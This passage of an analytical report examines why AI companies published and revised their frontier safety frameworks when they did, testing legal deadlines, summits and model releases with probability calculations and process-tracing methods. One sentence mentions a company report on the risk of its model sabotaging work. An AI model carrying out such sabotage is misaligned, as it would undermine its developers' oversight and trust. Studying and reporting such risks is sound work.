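The table shows the number of days from each document to whichever of the first three legal dates comes next. It omits xAI's revisions of August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

| Date | Document | Days to next legal date | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | 124 | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI version 2 | 109 | Lessons from testing, outside experts and experience |
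| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | 80 | The threats did not warrant protection against certain insiders |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta 1.1 | 19 | Not established |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | 101 | Work with experts, experience of earlier versions and evolving best practice |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance framework | 13 | California's law |
| February 2026, day unconfirmed | Microsoft's revision | 155 to 180 | One-year update after the EU code and the two state laws |
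| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | 159 | Some parts of the old policy had not worked as hoped |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | 122 | Readers had found two passages unclear |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | 107 | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | 95 | To give the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | 68 | To match a weapons threshold more closely to the threat |
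| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's compliance framework | 66 | Californian and European requirements |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | 25 | Mainly problems in defining a threshold for automated research |

The dates for Anthropic are the effective dates listed in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Google DeepMind announced both of its revisions on the same page, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which it updated in April 2026.

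Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta among five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, but the only Meta revision with an exact date is the one in July 2025. Amazon has no confirmed revision date.

The stated reasons mostly concern the companies' own experience. Neither OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) nor Flynn and colleagues mention a law or a summit, although OpenAI had told governments before Paris that a revision was coming. A company may have left out a legal motive, especially in a post meant to show leadership on safety. But Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all named the laws in documents written to comply with them, so they were generally willing to cite legal reasons.

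Some revisions also address what competitors might do. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic similarly justified version 3.0 by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. These passages help explain what the companies changed, but not why they published on a particular day.

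### Whether the dates bunch

The Future of Life Institute wrote that five companies published and updated their frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". This fairly describes the documents that companies wrote to comply with the law, but not their other revisions.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to give details of its compliance plan before the deadline. The document that METR's index dates to March 2026 must therefore be a later version. xAI published a revised framework two days before the deadline.

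OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, much later, on 28 May, 147 days after the California deadline and 66 days before European enforcement began. The delay does not mean that OpenAI broke the law, because SB 53 does not require a separate document and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework online. But the date fits only the European deadline, and only loosely, so legal deadlines can fail to explain the timing of even a document written for the law.

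The other revisions are more scattered. Eleven remain after excluding the two compliance frameworks and Microsoft's revision, which has no exact date. Two of the eleven, Meta 1.1 and Anthropic 3.4, came out in the 30 days before a legal date. The three 30-day periods before the legal dates cover 90 of the 519 days between 1 March 2025 and 2 August 2026. If the companies had chosen their dates at random, about 17 per cent of the revisions, or two of the eleven, would have fallen in those periods.

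This calculation is rough, because seven of the eleven revisions are Anthropic's and a company that has just revised its policy often makes small corrections soon afterwards. A strong effect of the deadlines on revision dates would still have been visible. The two revisions that fell close to a deadline provide little evidence of such an effect, because Meta's reason is unknown and the changes in Anthropic 3.4 concern matters such as how many employees may read an unredacted risk report.

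Anthropic and OpenAI have made bunching less likely by separating their legal documents from their main frameworks. Anthropic said its compliance framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and applied the relevant parts of it in its new legal document. Both companies can therefore meet a legal deadline with the separate document and revise their main framework at any time. Microsoft instead added the legal requirements to its existing framework.

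Model releases explain at least one date better than the laws do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, when all of the company's models still needed only level 2 safeguards. It narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

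Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one, which may be right. But the company relaxed a requirement in the weeks before it had to meet it, and the approaching requirement explains the date of the change much better than anything governments were doing in May 2025.

It is hard to test whether framework revisions generally coincide with model releases, because the large developers release models so often that almost any revision will fall near a release. In April 2025, OpenAI listed six systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, whose test results it had published when it released them.

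The same problem arises with legal events if we count more than the deadlines. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 a week before California enacted SB 53. Anthropic published its California framework on the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and its version 3.4 took effect on the day the EU signed the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that signing to 8 July 2026. Any of these matches would look significant on its own. We know that the RAISE Act signing does not explain the timing of Anthropic's California framework, because Anthropic named California's law and its deadline and did not mention New York's.

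### February 2026

Microsoft and Anthropic both revised their frameworks in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Neither company's explanation supports attributing its revision to the summit, although many companies had published frameworks around the Paris summit a year earlier.

Microsoft dated its new version only by month. The text links to a company post about security dated 3 February, so Microsoft probably finished the new version on that day or later. It could have been published before, during or after the summit. In the change log, Microsoft calls it a "one year update" following the completion of the EU code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. The listed changes include "aligning the scope" of the framework to that of regulations and adjusting how often Microsoft updates it to fit its legal obligations.

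Microsoft now uses laws such as those in Europe, California and New York, rather than a fixed computing threshold, to decide which models it screens automatically. It also promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, the period California allows.

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but did not set thresholds for either because it was still studying how to test for them. OpenAI's compliance framework covers the same two risks. Microsoft was probably following an outside list, since a company working only from its own research would be more likely to wait until it had a threshold before adding a risk.

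New York's law was not final when Microsoft wrote this. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Microsoft was preparing for a duty almost a year ahead, which is another reason revision dates need not fall close to legal deadlines.

Microsoft still credits the Seoul pledge in the opening paragraph of its 2026 revision, which could also mislead readers. The pledge helps explain why Microsoft has a framework, but not why it revised the framework in 2026. Anthropic similarly states in version 2.2 that its policy helps satisfy the Seoul pledge, although the only substantive change in that version was the one about insiders.

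Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February, eight days after the New Delhi summit opened and four days after it closed. A company that wanted to present a new framework at the summit would have published it earlier. Anthropic did not mention the summit in its announcement. It mentioned the European, Californian and New York rules, but as requirements it addressed through other documents, including its compliance framework.

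Anthropic gave reasons that concerned the policy itself. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

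Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the thresholds in the old policy, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". That difficulty gave the company a reason to rewrite its thresholds soon, with or without a summit. Anthropic did not say that this report determined the date, and a comprehensive rewrite must have started well before it.

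So Microsoft was mainly responding to new laws, and Anthropic mainly to problems with its own policy. Both revisions came out in the same month as the summit largely by coincidence.

Microsoft's update may also coincide with the New Delhi summit because both dates follow from the Paris summit. Microsoft's first framework was due by the Paris summit, so a one-year update falls in February 2026, and the New Delhi summit was held about a year after Paris. In that case, the dates would coincide even if Microsoft had paid no attention to New Delhi.

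Six companies published a first framework or draft in February 2025, when the Paris summit was the deadline for promised frameworks. None is known to have done so in February 2026, when the New Delhi summit came with no such deadline. The comparison is imperfect because the companies most willing to write a framework already had one by 2026, but six signatories had still not published the frameworks they had promised.

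## Whether the February 2025 cluster could be chance

Random dates cluster more than most people expect. If eight companies each picked a random day between the Seoul pledge and the opening of the Paris summit, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least two published within eight days of each other. Two frameworks in the same week would therefore need no special explanation, but about six came out in the same week in February 2025, which is very hard to explain by chance.

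### The calculation

Including uncertain cases, eight companies published a first framework between the pledge and the summit: Naver, Magic, Meta, G42, Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and xAI. The period from 21 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 has 266 days, counting both the first and the last. Suppose each company was equally likely to publish on any of those days, and no company's choice affected another's.

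Six of the eight companies, all except Naver and Magic, published in the last eight days, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Naver announced its framework on 17 June 2024 (Naver, 2024), and an English version is dated 7 August (Naver, 2024). Both dates are far outside that period.

The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of n independent events happen, when each has probability p:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

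Here n is 8, k is 6, and p is the chance that one random date falls in the last eight days.

1. p = 8/266, or about 0.0301.
2. The chance that six particular companies publish in those days and the other two do not is p⁶ × (1 − p)², or about 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. There are 8!/(6! × 2!) = 28 ways to choose the six companies, which brings the chance to about 1.95 × 10⁻⁸.
4. Seven or eight companies in the window would have been at least as striking. Those cases add about 0.02 × 10⁻⁸.

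The total is 1.97 × 10⁻⁸, so if the dates were random, the chance of getting such a cluster would be about 2 in 100 million. The chance that the dates were random is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible random timing was to begin with.

### Uncertain dates

Only Meta's and G42's publication dates are reasonably certain. Cohere's may be a day too late for the window, the exact dates of Microsoft's and Amazon's are unknown, and xAI published only a draft.

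A framework published after 10 February falls outside the 266 days, so removing it reduces both the number in the cluster and the total.

| Change | First frameworks in the window | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 1 in 51 million |
| Add 11 February to the period and the window | 6 of 8 | 1 in 26 million |
| Remove Cohere | 5 of 7 | 1 in 2 million |
| Remove xAI's draft instead | 5 of 7 | 1 in 2 million |
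| Remove both | 4 of 6 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Remove both and Microsoft | 3 of 5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Remove all of these and Amazon | 2 of 4 | 1 in 190 |

The last row keeps only Meta and G42 in the cluster. Chance is still a poor explanation at 1 in 190, but that probability is much higher than 1 in 51 million. Most of the difference comes from three documents whose exact publication days no one has established.

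The last row is also too strict. It excludes Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere because they might have been slightly late, though all three published at about the time of the summit. A fairer test counts any date in February. If the period runs to 28 February, it has 284 days, 28 of them in February. The chance that at least six of eight random dates fall in that month is about 1 in 46,000. This is probably the best single figure, because it doesn't require guessing the day where only the month is known.

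Including NVIDIA makes little difference. Its framework missed the deadline but appears in METR's March 2025 comparison, so adding it as a ninth framework means extending the period to 31 March, or 315 days. The chance of six of the nine falling in the original eight-day window is then about 1 in 47 million. The extra miss raises the probability and the longer period lowers it, so the two changes almost cancel out. If we add NVIDIA as a miss but keep the period at 266 days, the chance is 1 in 17 million.

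One could also argue for leaving out Magic, one of the later signatories. That would give six of seven and a chance of about 1 in 200 million, but keeping Magic is more cautious.

### Choosing the window afterwards

The eight-day window starts on 3 February because Meta published that day, so the window was chosen to fit the dates. Widening it to the last 30 days reduces this problem. This raises p to 30/266, and the chance of six or more out of eight falling in the window is then about 1 in 21,000.

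The 30-day window is also an arbitrary choice, but only the start could vary, because the pledge had fixed the end in advance. Someone looking for a cluster could have stretched the window back to take in the latest framework, the latest two, and so on up to all eight. Picking the most striking of these eight windows can raise the chance of a false alarm at most eightfold, from about 2 in 100 million to 16 in 100 million.

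If there had been no pledge, and a cluster in any eight-day stretch would have attracted attention, the relevant probability would be that of a cluster in at least one such stretch. The 266 days contain 259 of them. Multiplying the probability for a single stretch by 259 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 200,000, and the true figure is lower because the stretches overlap.

Stein-Perlman's forecast in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* gives a window, 4 to 10 February, that was not chosen after the fact. Excluding Meta and Cohere, whose dates fall just outside it, leaves six companies. Four of them published in the window, if Amazon and Microsoft were on time. If publication dates were random, the chance of at least four falling in the window would be about 1 in 145,000. Stein-Perlman may have had inside information, but that would not make random dates more likely to cluster.

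### Companies that influence each other

The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. The formula multiplies the companies' chances together, which is correct only if knowing one company's date doesn't help predict the others'.

These companies had many connections. The National (2025) reported on 9 February that G42 and Microsoft had announced a joint Responsible AI Foundation. The publication dates of two partners preparing for the same week are hardly independent, though the announcement doesn't show that they coordinated their frameworks. Several of the companies also had METR and the Frontier Model Forum as shared advisers.

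One rough correction is to count linked companies as a single decision. If G42 and Microsoft count as one, five of the seven decisions fall in the window, and the chance of that is 1 in 2 million. If Meta and Amazon join them in one group of four, three of the five decisions do, and the chance is 1 in 3,800. In the extreme case, all six companies acted as one, leaving three independent decisions: Naver's, Magic's and the group's. The chance that at least one of those would fall in the last eight days is 9 per cent, which is high enough that the timing would not be surprising.

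The whole result therefore depends on how closely the companies followed each other, which nobody has measured. The extreme case is hard to believe, though, because companies could have copied Meta's timing within a week only if they already had a framework nearly ready. The obvious explanation for six companies having one nearly ready at the same time is that they had the same deadline. If that deadline linked them, their dates were related to the summit, and a link between the companies would undermine that conclusion only if it had nothing to do with the summit.

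A rising rate of publication could also produce a cluster without any deadline. Frameworks take months to write, so companies that started after Seoul were more likely to finish in February 2025 than in June 2024. But even if a framework was three times as likely to appear on each of the last eight days as on an average day of the period, the chance of at least six of the eight frameworks appearing on those days would be only about 1 in 78,000.

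A trend of that kind, with companies publishing whenever they were ready, should also have continued after the summit, but METR's count stayed at twelve companies from March to December 2025.

Restricting the choice to weekdays raises p only from 3.0 to 3.2 per cent, because six of the period's 190 weekdays fall between 3 and 10 February.

### Google DeepMind's single date

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for Google DeepMind's first framework, which came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The previous company to publish its first framework was OpenAI, on 18 December 2023. The last four days before the summit make up 2.6 per cent of the 155 days from that date to the eve of the summit.

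This evidence is weaker than it looks because other dates would also have seemed significant. If Google DeepMind had published just before a vote on California's SB 1047, a European vote on AI, a large product launch or a rival's announcement, people could have connected the framework with that event instead. If there were five such events in the period, including the summit, and they were well spread out, a random date would have a 20/155, or 13 per cent, chance of falling in the four days before one of them. If a date in the four days starting with an event would have seemed equally significant, as a response rather than a preparation, the chance is 26 per cent.

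The starting date is also arbitrary. Starting from Hassabis's February remarks and allowing the whole week before the summit gives about 6 per cent instead, and neither choice is clearly better.

After the same correction, a cluster is still much harder to attribute to chance than a single date. Five events with a window on each side make ten windows. Allowing for all ten raises the chance of a coincidence for Google DeepMind from 2.6 to 26 per cent, which is unremarkable. For the February cluster, it raises the chance from 2 in 100 million to at most 20 in 100 million, or 1 in 5 million. Each additional independent date in the window reduces the chance of a coincidence by a large factor, which far outweighs the small increase from each additional event we might have noticed.

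A single error could also remove a coincidence that rests on one date. If Google DeepMind's framework had actually gone online a week earlier, there would be no coincidence to explain. By contrast, the February cluster would be very unlikely to arise by chance even without Cohere and xAI.

Google DeepMind's second date is 4 February 2025, when it announced version 2.0 of its framework, six days before the Paris summit. The calculation for February leaves this date out because version 2.0 was a revision. If the date were random within the 266 days, it would have a 2.6 per cent chance of falling between 4 and 10 February, and the chance of both coincidences together would be about 1 in 1,500. But the company had planned since May 2024 to have its framework working by early 2025. If we assume it would have published the revision between January and March regardless of the summit, the chance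 for the second date rises to 7 in 90, and the chance of both to about 1 in 500. That is stronger evidence than either date alone, though it still depends on which other events would have looked significant.

### What the calculation rules out

The February calculation tests only whether companies picked their days independently and roughly evenly across the period, which they almost certainly did not. Some other event that week could have produced the same cluster, but the pledge had named the summit as the deadline almost nine months earlier, and five of the six companies mentioned the pledge in the framework or its announcement. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the dates were related to the summit.

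As with Stein-Perlman's forecast, the result would be exactly the same whether or not the frameworks would have existed without the summit.

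## What publication dates can and cannot show about causes

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, published its first framework three days before the Paris summit. It may have written the framework only because it had promised one, or it may have finished a draft months earlier and waited for a week when ministers and journalists would be paying attention. It may also have copied a competitor or been preparing for a law. The date fits all of these explanations, so we have to look at what else each one predicts.

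### The dates each explanation predicts

The deadline is the most convincing explanation for when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks. Anthropic's policy was public from September 2023, but the three companies published nothing similar for more than sixteen months, until about the time they had promised to. If companies wrote frameworks because of the pledge, signatories should mostly have published just before the deadline, and comparable companies that had promised nothing should not have published. A few late or missing frameworks would not be surprising, since the pledge had no penalty. Magic is harder to explain because it published months before its name appeared on the list of signatories.

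Other companies may have intended to publish anyway and chosen a summit for the attention. The best example is Google DeepMind, which published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit and the second six days before the Paris summit, when it had no obligation to publish. Attention can be valuable to a company. SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

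If attention were the main motive, we would expect companies to have released frameworks and revisions before every summit, whether or not they had promised anything. No company published a framework in the week before Bletchley, none is known to have timed one for New Delhi, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released a revision for Paris.

A company might also have planned to publish a framework sometime in 2025 and chosen the week to meet its pledge. The pledge would then have affected when the framework was published, but not whether it was. A company that wrote its framework only because of the pledge would have published on the same day, so publication dates are least useful for telling these two cases apart.

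The early dates fit fairly well with the idea that companies imitated each other. OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic, Google DeepMind 151 days after OpenAI, and Naver 31 days after Google DeepMind. Anthropic's framework took about three months to write, so the first two gaps are long enough for a company to have read a rival's framework and written its own. Each new framework also made the next one easier to write and made it more embarrassing for a company not to have one.

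No company is known to have published a first framework in the last months of 2024, and then about six did so at almost the same time. If companies were mainly copying each other, the pace of publication should have kept rising instead. Companies could have copied Meta's choice of week, but only if something else had already led them to write a draft.

The remaining possibility is that all the companies were responding to something other than the summit or each other. *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of political scientist Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide for students, gives the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter causes both. For frameworks, the common cause could be the growing ability of AI models or the approach of new laws.

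In January 2025, Pistillo gave both as reasons for working on frameworks. If rising capabilities had prompted publication, each company should have published when its own models became worrying. Cohere, G42 and Meta were building very different models, so they would have had little reason to publish within about a week of each other.

If expected laws had prompted companies to publish their frameworks, the publication dates would likely have been different. Companies could give their frameworks to EU regulators without publishing them, and the duties behind the European code did not begin until August 2025. The prospect of a law might even have led companies to delay publication or keep their commitments vague, since a law could penalize them for violating their own frameworks. California's law later did this, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

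So neither capabilities nor laws can explain why companies published in that week in February, though they could still explain why companies had started writing. A company might have begun its framework because of the European code and finished it that week because of the Paris summit, in which case the pledge affected only the timing.

### When the effect comes before the cause

A company can respond to an event before it happens if it knows the event is coming. Three AI companies, for example, knew about the idea for the Bletchley summit before the public did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June.

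Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the three, and he probably started work on the company's policy around mid-June, weeks after that meeting. The policy predates the summit by 43 days, but Amodei knew about the proposal before he began drafting and may have written the policy partly with a summit in mind.

The same meeting also makes it harder to treat the summit as an outside influence on the companies, because their leaders had helped to suggest it. If Amodei was already worried enough about severe risks to press the Prime Minister for a summit, that worry could also have led him to write a policy, making it a common cause of both.

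Anticipation also makes it harder to judge the Seoul pledge's effect. Companies must have discussed its text before they agreed to it on 21 May 2024, so a framework drafted in the first week of May could still have been a response to the pledge. The company's lawyers might, for example, have seen the proposed wording in April.

Companies can also influence governments. The UK Government said its October 2023 paper on safety processes consolidated ideas from companies, academics and civil society groups that had worked with it "throughout its development". It also said that several companies were already practising responsible capability scaling. A company whose framework resembles the paper may be following government advice, or the government may have been describing what the company already did.

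Similarly, Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul pledge drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's had been public for only four days when companies agreed to the pledge, so officials probably could not have used it much unless they had seen it earlier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's had been available for months. A signatory that wrote a framework to satisfy the pledge was therefore partly imitating Anthropic and OpenAI, even if it did not know this.

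Imitation and the pledge are hard to treat as competing explanations. In his Bletchley speech, Amodei called policies like Anthropic's a "prototype" for regulation. He wanted governments to learn from companies and companies to learn from each other. If that happened, the question of whether Meta was responding to governments or to Anthropic would have no clear answer.

### The companies that chose to sign

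Companies chose whether to sign the Seoul pledge, and those already inclined to publish a framework had more reason to sign because the promise would be easier for them to keep. Signatories could therefore be more likely to publish than other companies even if signing had no effect.

An earlier pledge offers a way to look for this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

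Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul pledge. The six highest scorers among those ten all had a framework by about the time of the Paris summit. Of the other four, Cohere also had one, NVIDIA published its framework late, and IBM and Inflection published none. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon received high scores before they had published a framework, so their frameworks could not have raised those scores.

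This suggests that some companies are better at keeping such promises, or at documenting that they have. All six leaders belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and most are very large, so they have staff for this kind of work. The pledge may still have been necessary, because a company that reliably keeps its promises may not act until it has made one. Meta kept many of its White House promises without writing a framework.

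### What companies outside the pledge did

Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign is one way to check whether the pledge mattered. If both groups published safety frameworks at the same rate, the pledge probably made little difference. But there are very few such companies to compare, because most leading developers signed.

All twelve companies with frameworks in METR's index in December 2025 had signed the Seoul pledge. None of the six companies that made the White House commitments but not the Seoul pledge (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) was in the index. The pledge may not fully explain this difference, because several of the six mainly build products on other companies' models or supply services to developers, and so had less reason to write a framework whether or not they signed.

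Chinese developers are a better comparison. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul pledge, but they joined a domestic one in December 2024. According to Pistillo, the domestic pledge committed companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risks throughout development and deployment. That is close to what a framework does, but none of the three companies was in METR's index either.

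Three Chinese companies did agree to the Seoul pledge, Zhipu at the summit and MiniMax and 01.AI later, but Zhang and colleagues reported in November 2025 that none of the three had published the framework it had promised. Signing therefore made no visible difference among these six Chinese companies. The pledge may have worked only where companies already expected journalists and campaigners to criticize them for breaking it, or where their own governments cared about it, but six companies are too few to tell.

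METR's index may also be skewed toward companies that signed the Seoul pledge. METR introduces the index by describing that pledge, so it has more reason to look for a signatory's document than for one from a company that did not sign.

### Process tracing

With few companies to compare, it helps to look more closely at each one. Process tracing tests explanations with evidence from inside a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of evidence selected and analysed in light of particular hypotheses. He recommends starting with a timeline and then asking which items on it would help to decide between the explanations.

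The value of a piece of evidence depends on two things, according to Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*. One is how firmly the explanation predicts it. The other is whether competing explanations predict it as well. Combining the two gives four kinds of test:

- **Hoop test:** The explanation firmly predicts the evidence, but so do others. If a suspect was not in town on the day of a murder, he is innocent. If he was, he is still only one of many people who were there.
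- **Smoking-gun test:** Hardly anything else would produce the evidence, but the explanation does not guarantee it. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is probably guilty, while one without a gun may have thrown it away.
- **Doubly decisive test:** The explanation firmly predicts the evidence and nothing else does. A bank's camera that records the robbers' faces can convict the guilty and clear the innocent.
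- **Straw-in-the-wind test:** The evidence slightly favours one explanation but settles nothing. No written order from Hitler for the Holocaust survives, yet historians agree that he gave one.

Van Evera considers doubly decisive tests rare and says that political scientists mostly work with straw-in-the-wind tests. Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze" to show how weaker tests can add up. Holmes has three suspects for the death of a racehorse trainer. Hoop tests rule out the trainer himself and a stranger lurking near the stable. Several small clues then point to the horse, which had kicked the trainer.

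Elimination works in the story because only one suspect struck the blow, but a framework can have several causes. Collier's original article did not allow for rival explanations being true together, though he accepted in a note he added in 2019 that they sometimes can be. Amazon might never have published without the pledge, and it might also have missed the deadline without METR's advice. Showing that METR helped Amazon therefore does not show that the pledge was unimportant.

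### How strong each piece of evidence is

The same fact can be a strong test of one claim and a weak test of another, so the table lists the claim that each fact is used to test.

| Evidence | Claim | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six first frameworks appeared around the Paris summit | The summit affected when companies published | Close to a smoking gun | Passed |
| The same dates | The pledge caused those frameworks to exist | A loose hoop | Passed, with little gain |
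| Three companies published before the pledge | The pledge caused every framework to exist | Hoop | Failed |
| Microsoft traced its framework's "genesis" to the pledge | The pledge caused Microsoft's framework to exist | Smoking gun, if Microsoft meant it literally | Passed |
| Anthropic wrote "this motivated the publication" | The British government caused Anthropic to publish | Straw in the wind | Unclear |
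| Many signatories missed the deadline | Signing was enough to make a company publish | Hoop | Failed |
| The same missed deadlines | The pledge caused some frameworks to exist | Straw in the wind | Slightly against |

The February dates are only a weak test of the claim that a framework exists because of the pledge. A company that wrote its framework because of the pledge would probably publish near the deadline, but it might be late, as NVIDIA was, so a date far from the Paris summit would make the claim less likely without ruling it out. A date before anyone had proposed the pledge would rule it out, which is why Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are so useful. Google DeepMind's is less clear-cut, because the company had probably already seen a draft of the pledge.

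Anthropic's sentence is weak evidence mainly because "this" could refer to British advocacy or to the company's own opinion. The next paragraph of Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* slightly favours the second reading, since it calls the policy a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". But a company that adopts a policy unilaterally, without waiting for its competitors, may still have been encouraged by a government.

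The missed deadlines show only that the promise did not cause every company to publish on time; it may still have caused some companies to act.

Classifying Microsoft's statement takes more judgement. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about the origins of the First World War. Some historians treat a secret meeting between the Kaiser and his military leaders in December 1912 as proof of a plot to start a major war. Critics reply that the Kaiser often said warlike things he did not mean. Both sides accept that the meeting took place but disagree about whether anything other than a plot would explain it. Similarly, we need to know whether a company would write "has its genesis in" for any reason other than that it was true.

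### Why a company might misstate its reasons

A company might give a government too much credit out of politeness, especially if the government is hosting it. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* mentions that the company also sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October 2023. That letter apparently included the sentence about its motive, so Anthropic wrote the sentence for the officials who had asked the questions. Anthropic had not mentioned Britain when it announced the policy publicly sixteen days earlier.

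Companies also have political reasons to credit governments. A company that prefers voluntary promises to laws will want to show that the promises work, while one that wants regulation may want to present governments as already in charge. In its 2023 reply to the British request, Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models. A company with that position has less to lose by crediting its framework to an agreement that governments organised.

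Even so, Microsoft could have been polite without using the word "genesis". Amazon acknowledged the pledge by calling its framework "consistent with" it. Microsoft made a specific claim about where its framework came from, and the company would be embarrassed if a former employee produced a draft from 2023, before the pledge.

The opposite temptation is to exaggerate the company's own initiative, since customers and potential employees may think better of a developer that acted before anyone asked. Anthropic had a further reason: it wanted its policy to influence future regulation, and a government would be less impressed by a policy to copy if it had inspired that policy itself.

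The most believable statements about a policy's origins neither flatter governments nor credit the speaker's own company. At Bletchley, Amodei told governments that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested policies like Anthropic's. Crediting a small non-profit did much less for Anthropic than flattery or claiming the idea would have, although some association with independent experts probably helped its reputation.

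### An example with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change our minds. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Imagine a signatory that published its framework just before the Paris summit. One possible explanation is that the deadline caused the company to write it. For simplicity, assume the only alternative is that the company would have published one eventually anyway and the deadline only set the date. All the figures below are illustrative rather than measured.

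Suppose that, before considering the publication date, there is a 50 per cent probability that a company wrote its framework because of the summit deadline. If it did, the probability that it would publish just before the summit might be 0.9. If it was going to publish anyway, that probability might be 0.7, because it cared somewhat less about finishing on time. Publication just before the summit would then multiply the odds that the deadline was the cause by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, raising the probability from 50 to 56 per cent.

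Suppose the company also states that its framework originated in the pledge. Perhaps 30 per cent of companies would write this if it were true, since most would choose vaguer words, and 5 per cent would write it if it were false. The statement then multiplies the odds that the framework originated in the pledge by 6.

| Evidence | Factor for the latest item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
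| None | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Date just before the summit | 1.3 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| Date and a specific statement of origin | 6 | 7.7 to 1 | 89% |
| Date and the same statement, if 15% would write it falsely | 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| Date and no such statement | 0.74 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |

The statement is much stronger evidence than the date, though it becomes much weaker if companies often flatter governments. Its absence lowers the probability only from 56 to 49 per cent, which is typical of a smoking-gun test. The vaguer wording from Amazon and G42 therefore should not count heavily against the pledge as a cause.

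The answer depends on the figures used. If both kinds of company were equally likely to publish on time, the date would provide no evidence about the cause. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4, perhaps because the company already had detailed internal rules, would reach only 66 per cent after accounting for the date and the statement.

The same date is much better evidence that the summit had some effect. If publication were equally likely on any of the 266 days from the pledge to the summit's opening, the probability of its falling in the last eight would be 0.03. Even if the deadline only set the date, the probability is 0.7, about 23 times higher. We can therefore be fairly confident that the summit affected the date, but we remain unsure whether it caused the document.

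The six companies' factors of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 cannot simply be multiplied to give about 4.5, which would turn even odds into a probability of 82 per cent. Each company's framework has its own history, and G42's date is very weak evidence about whether Amazon would have written a framework without the pledge.

### The word "following"

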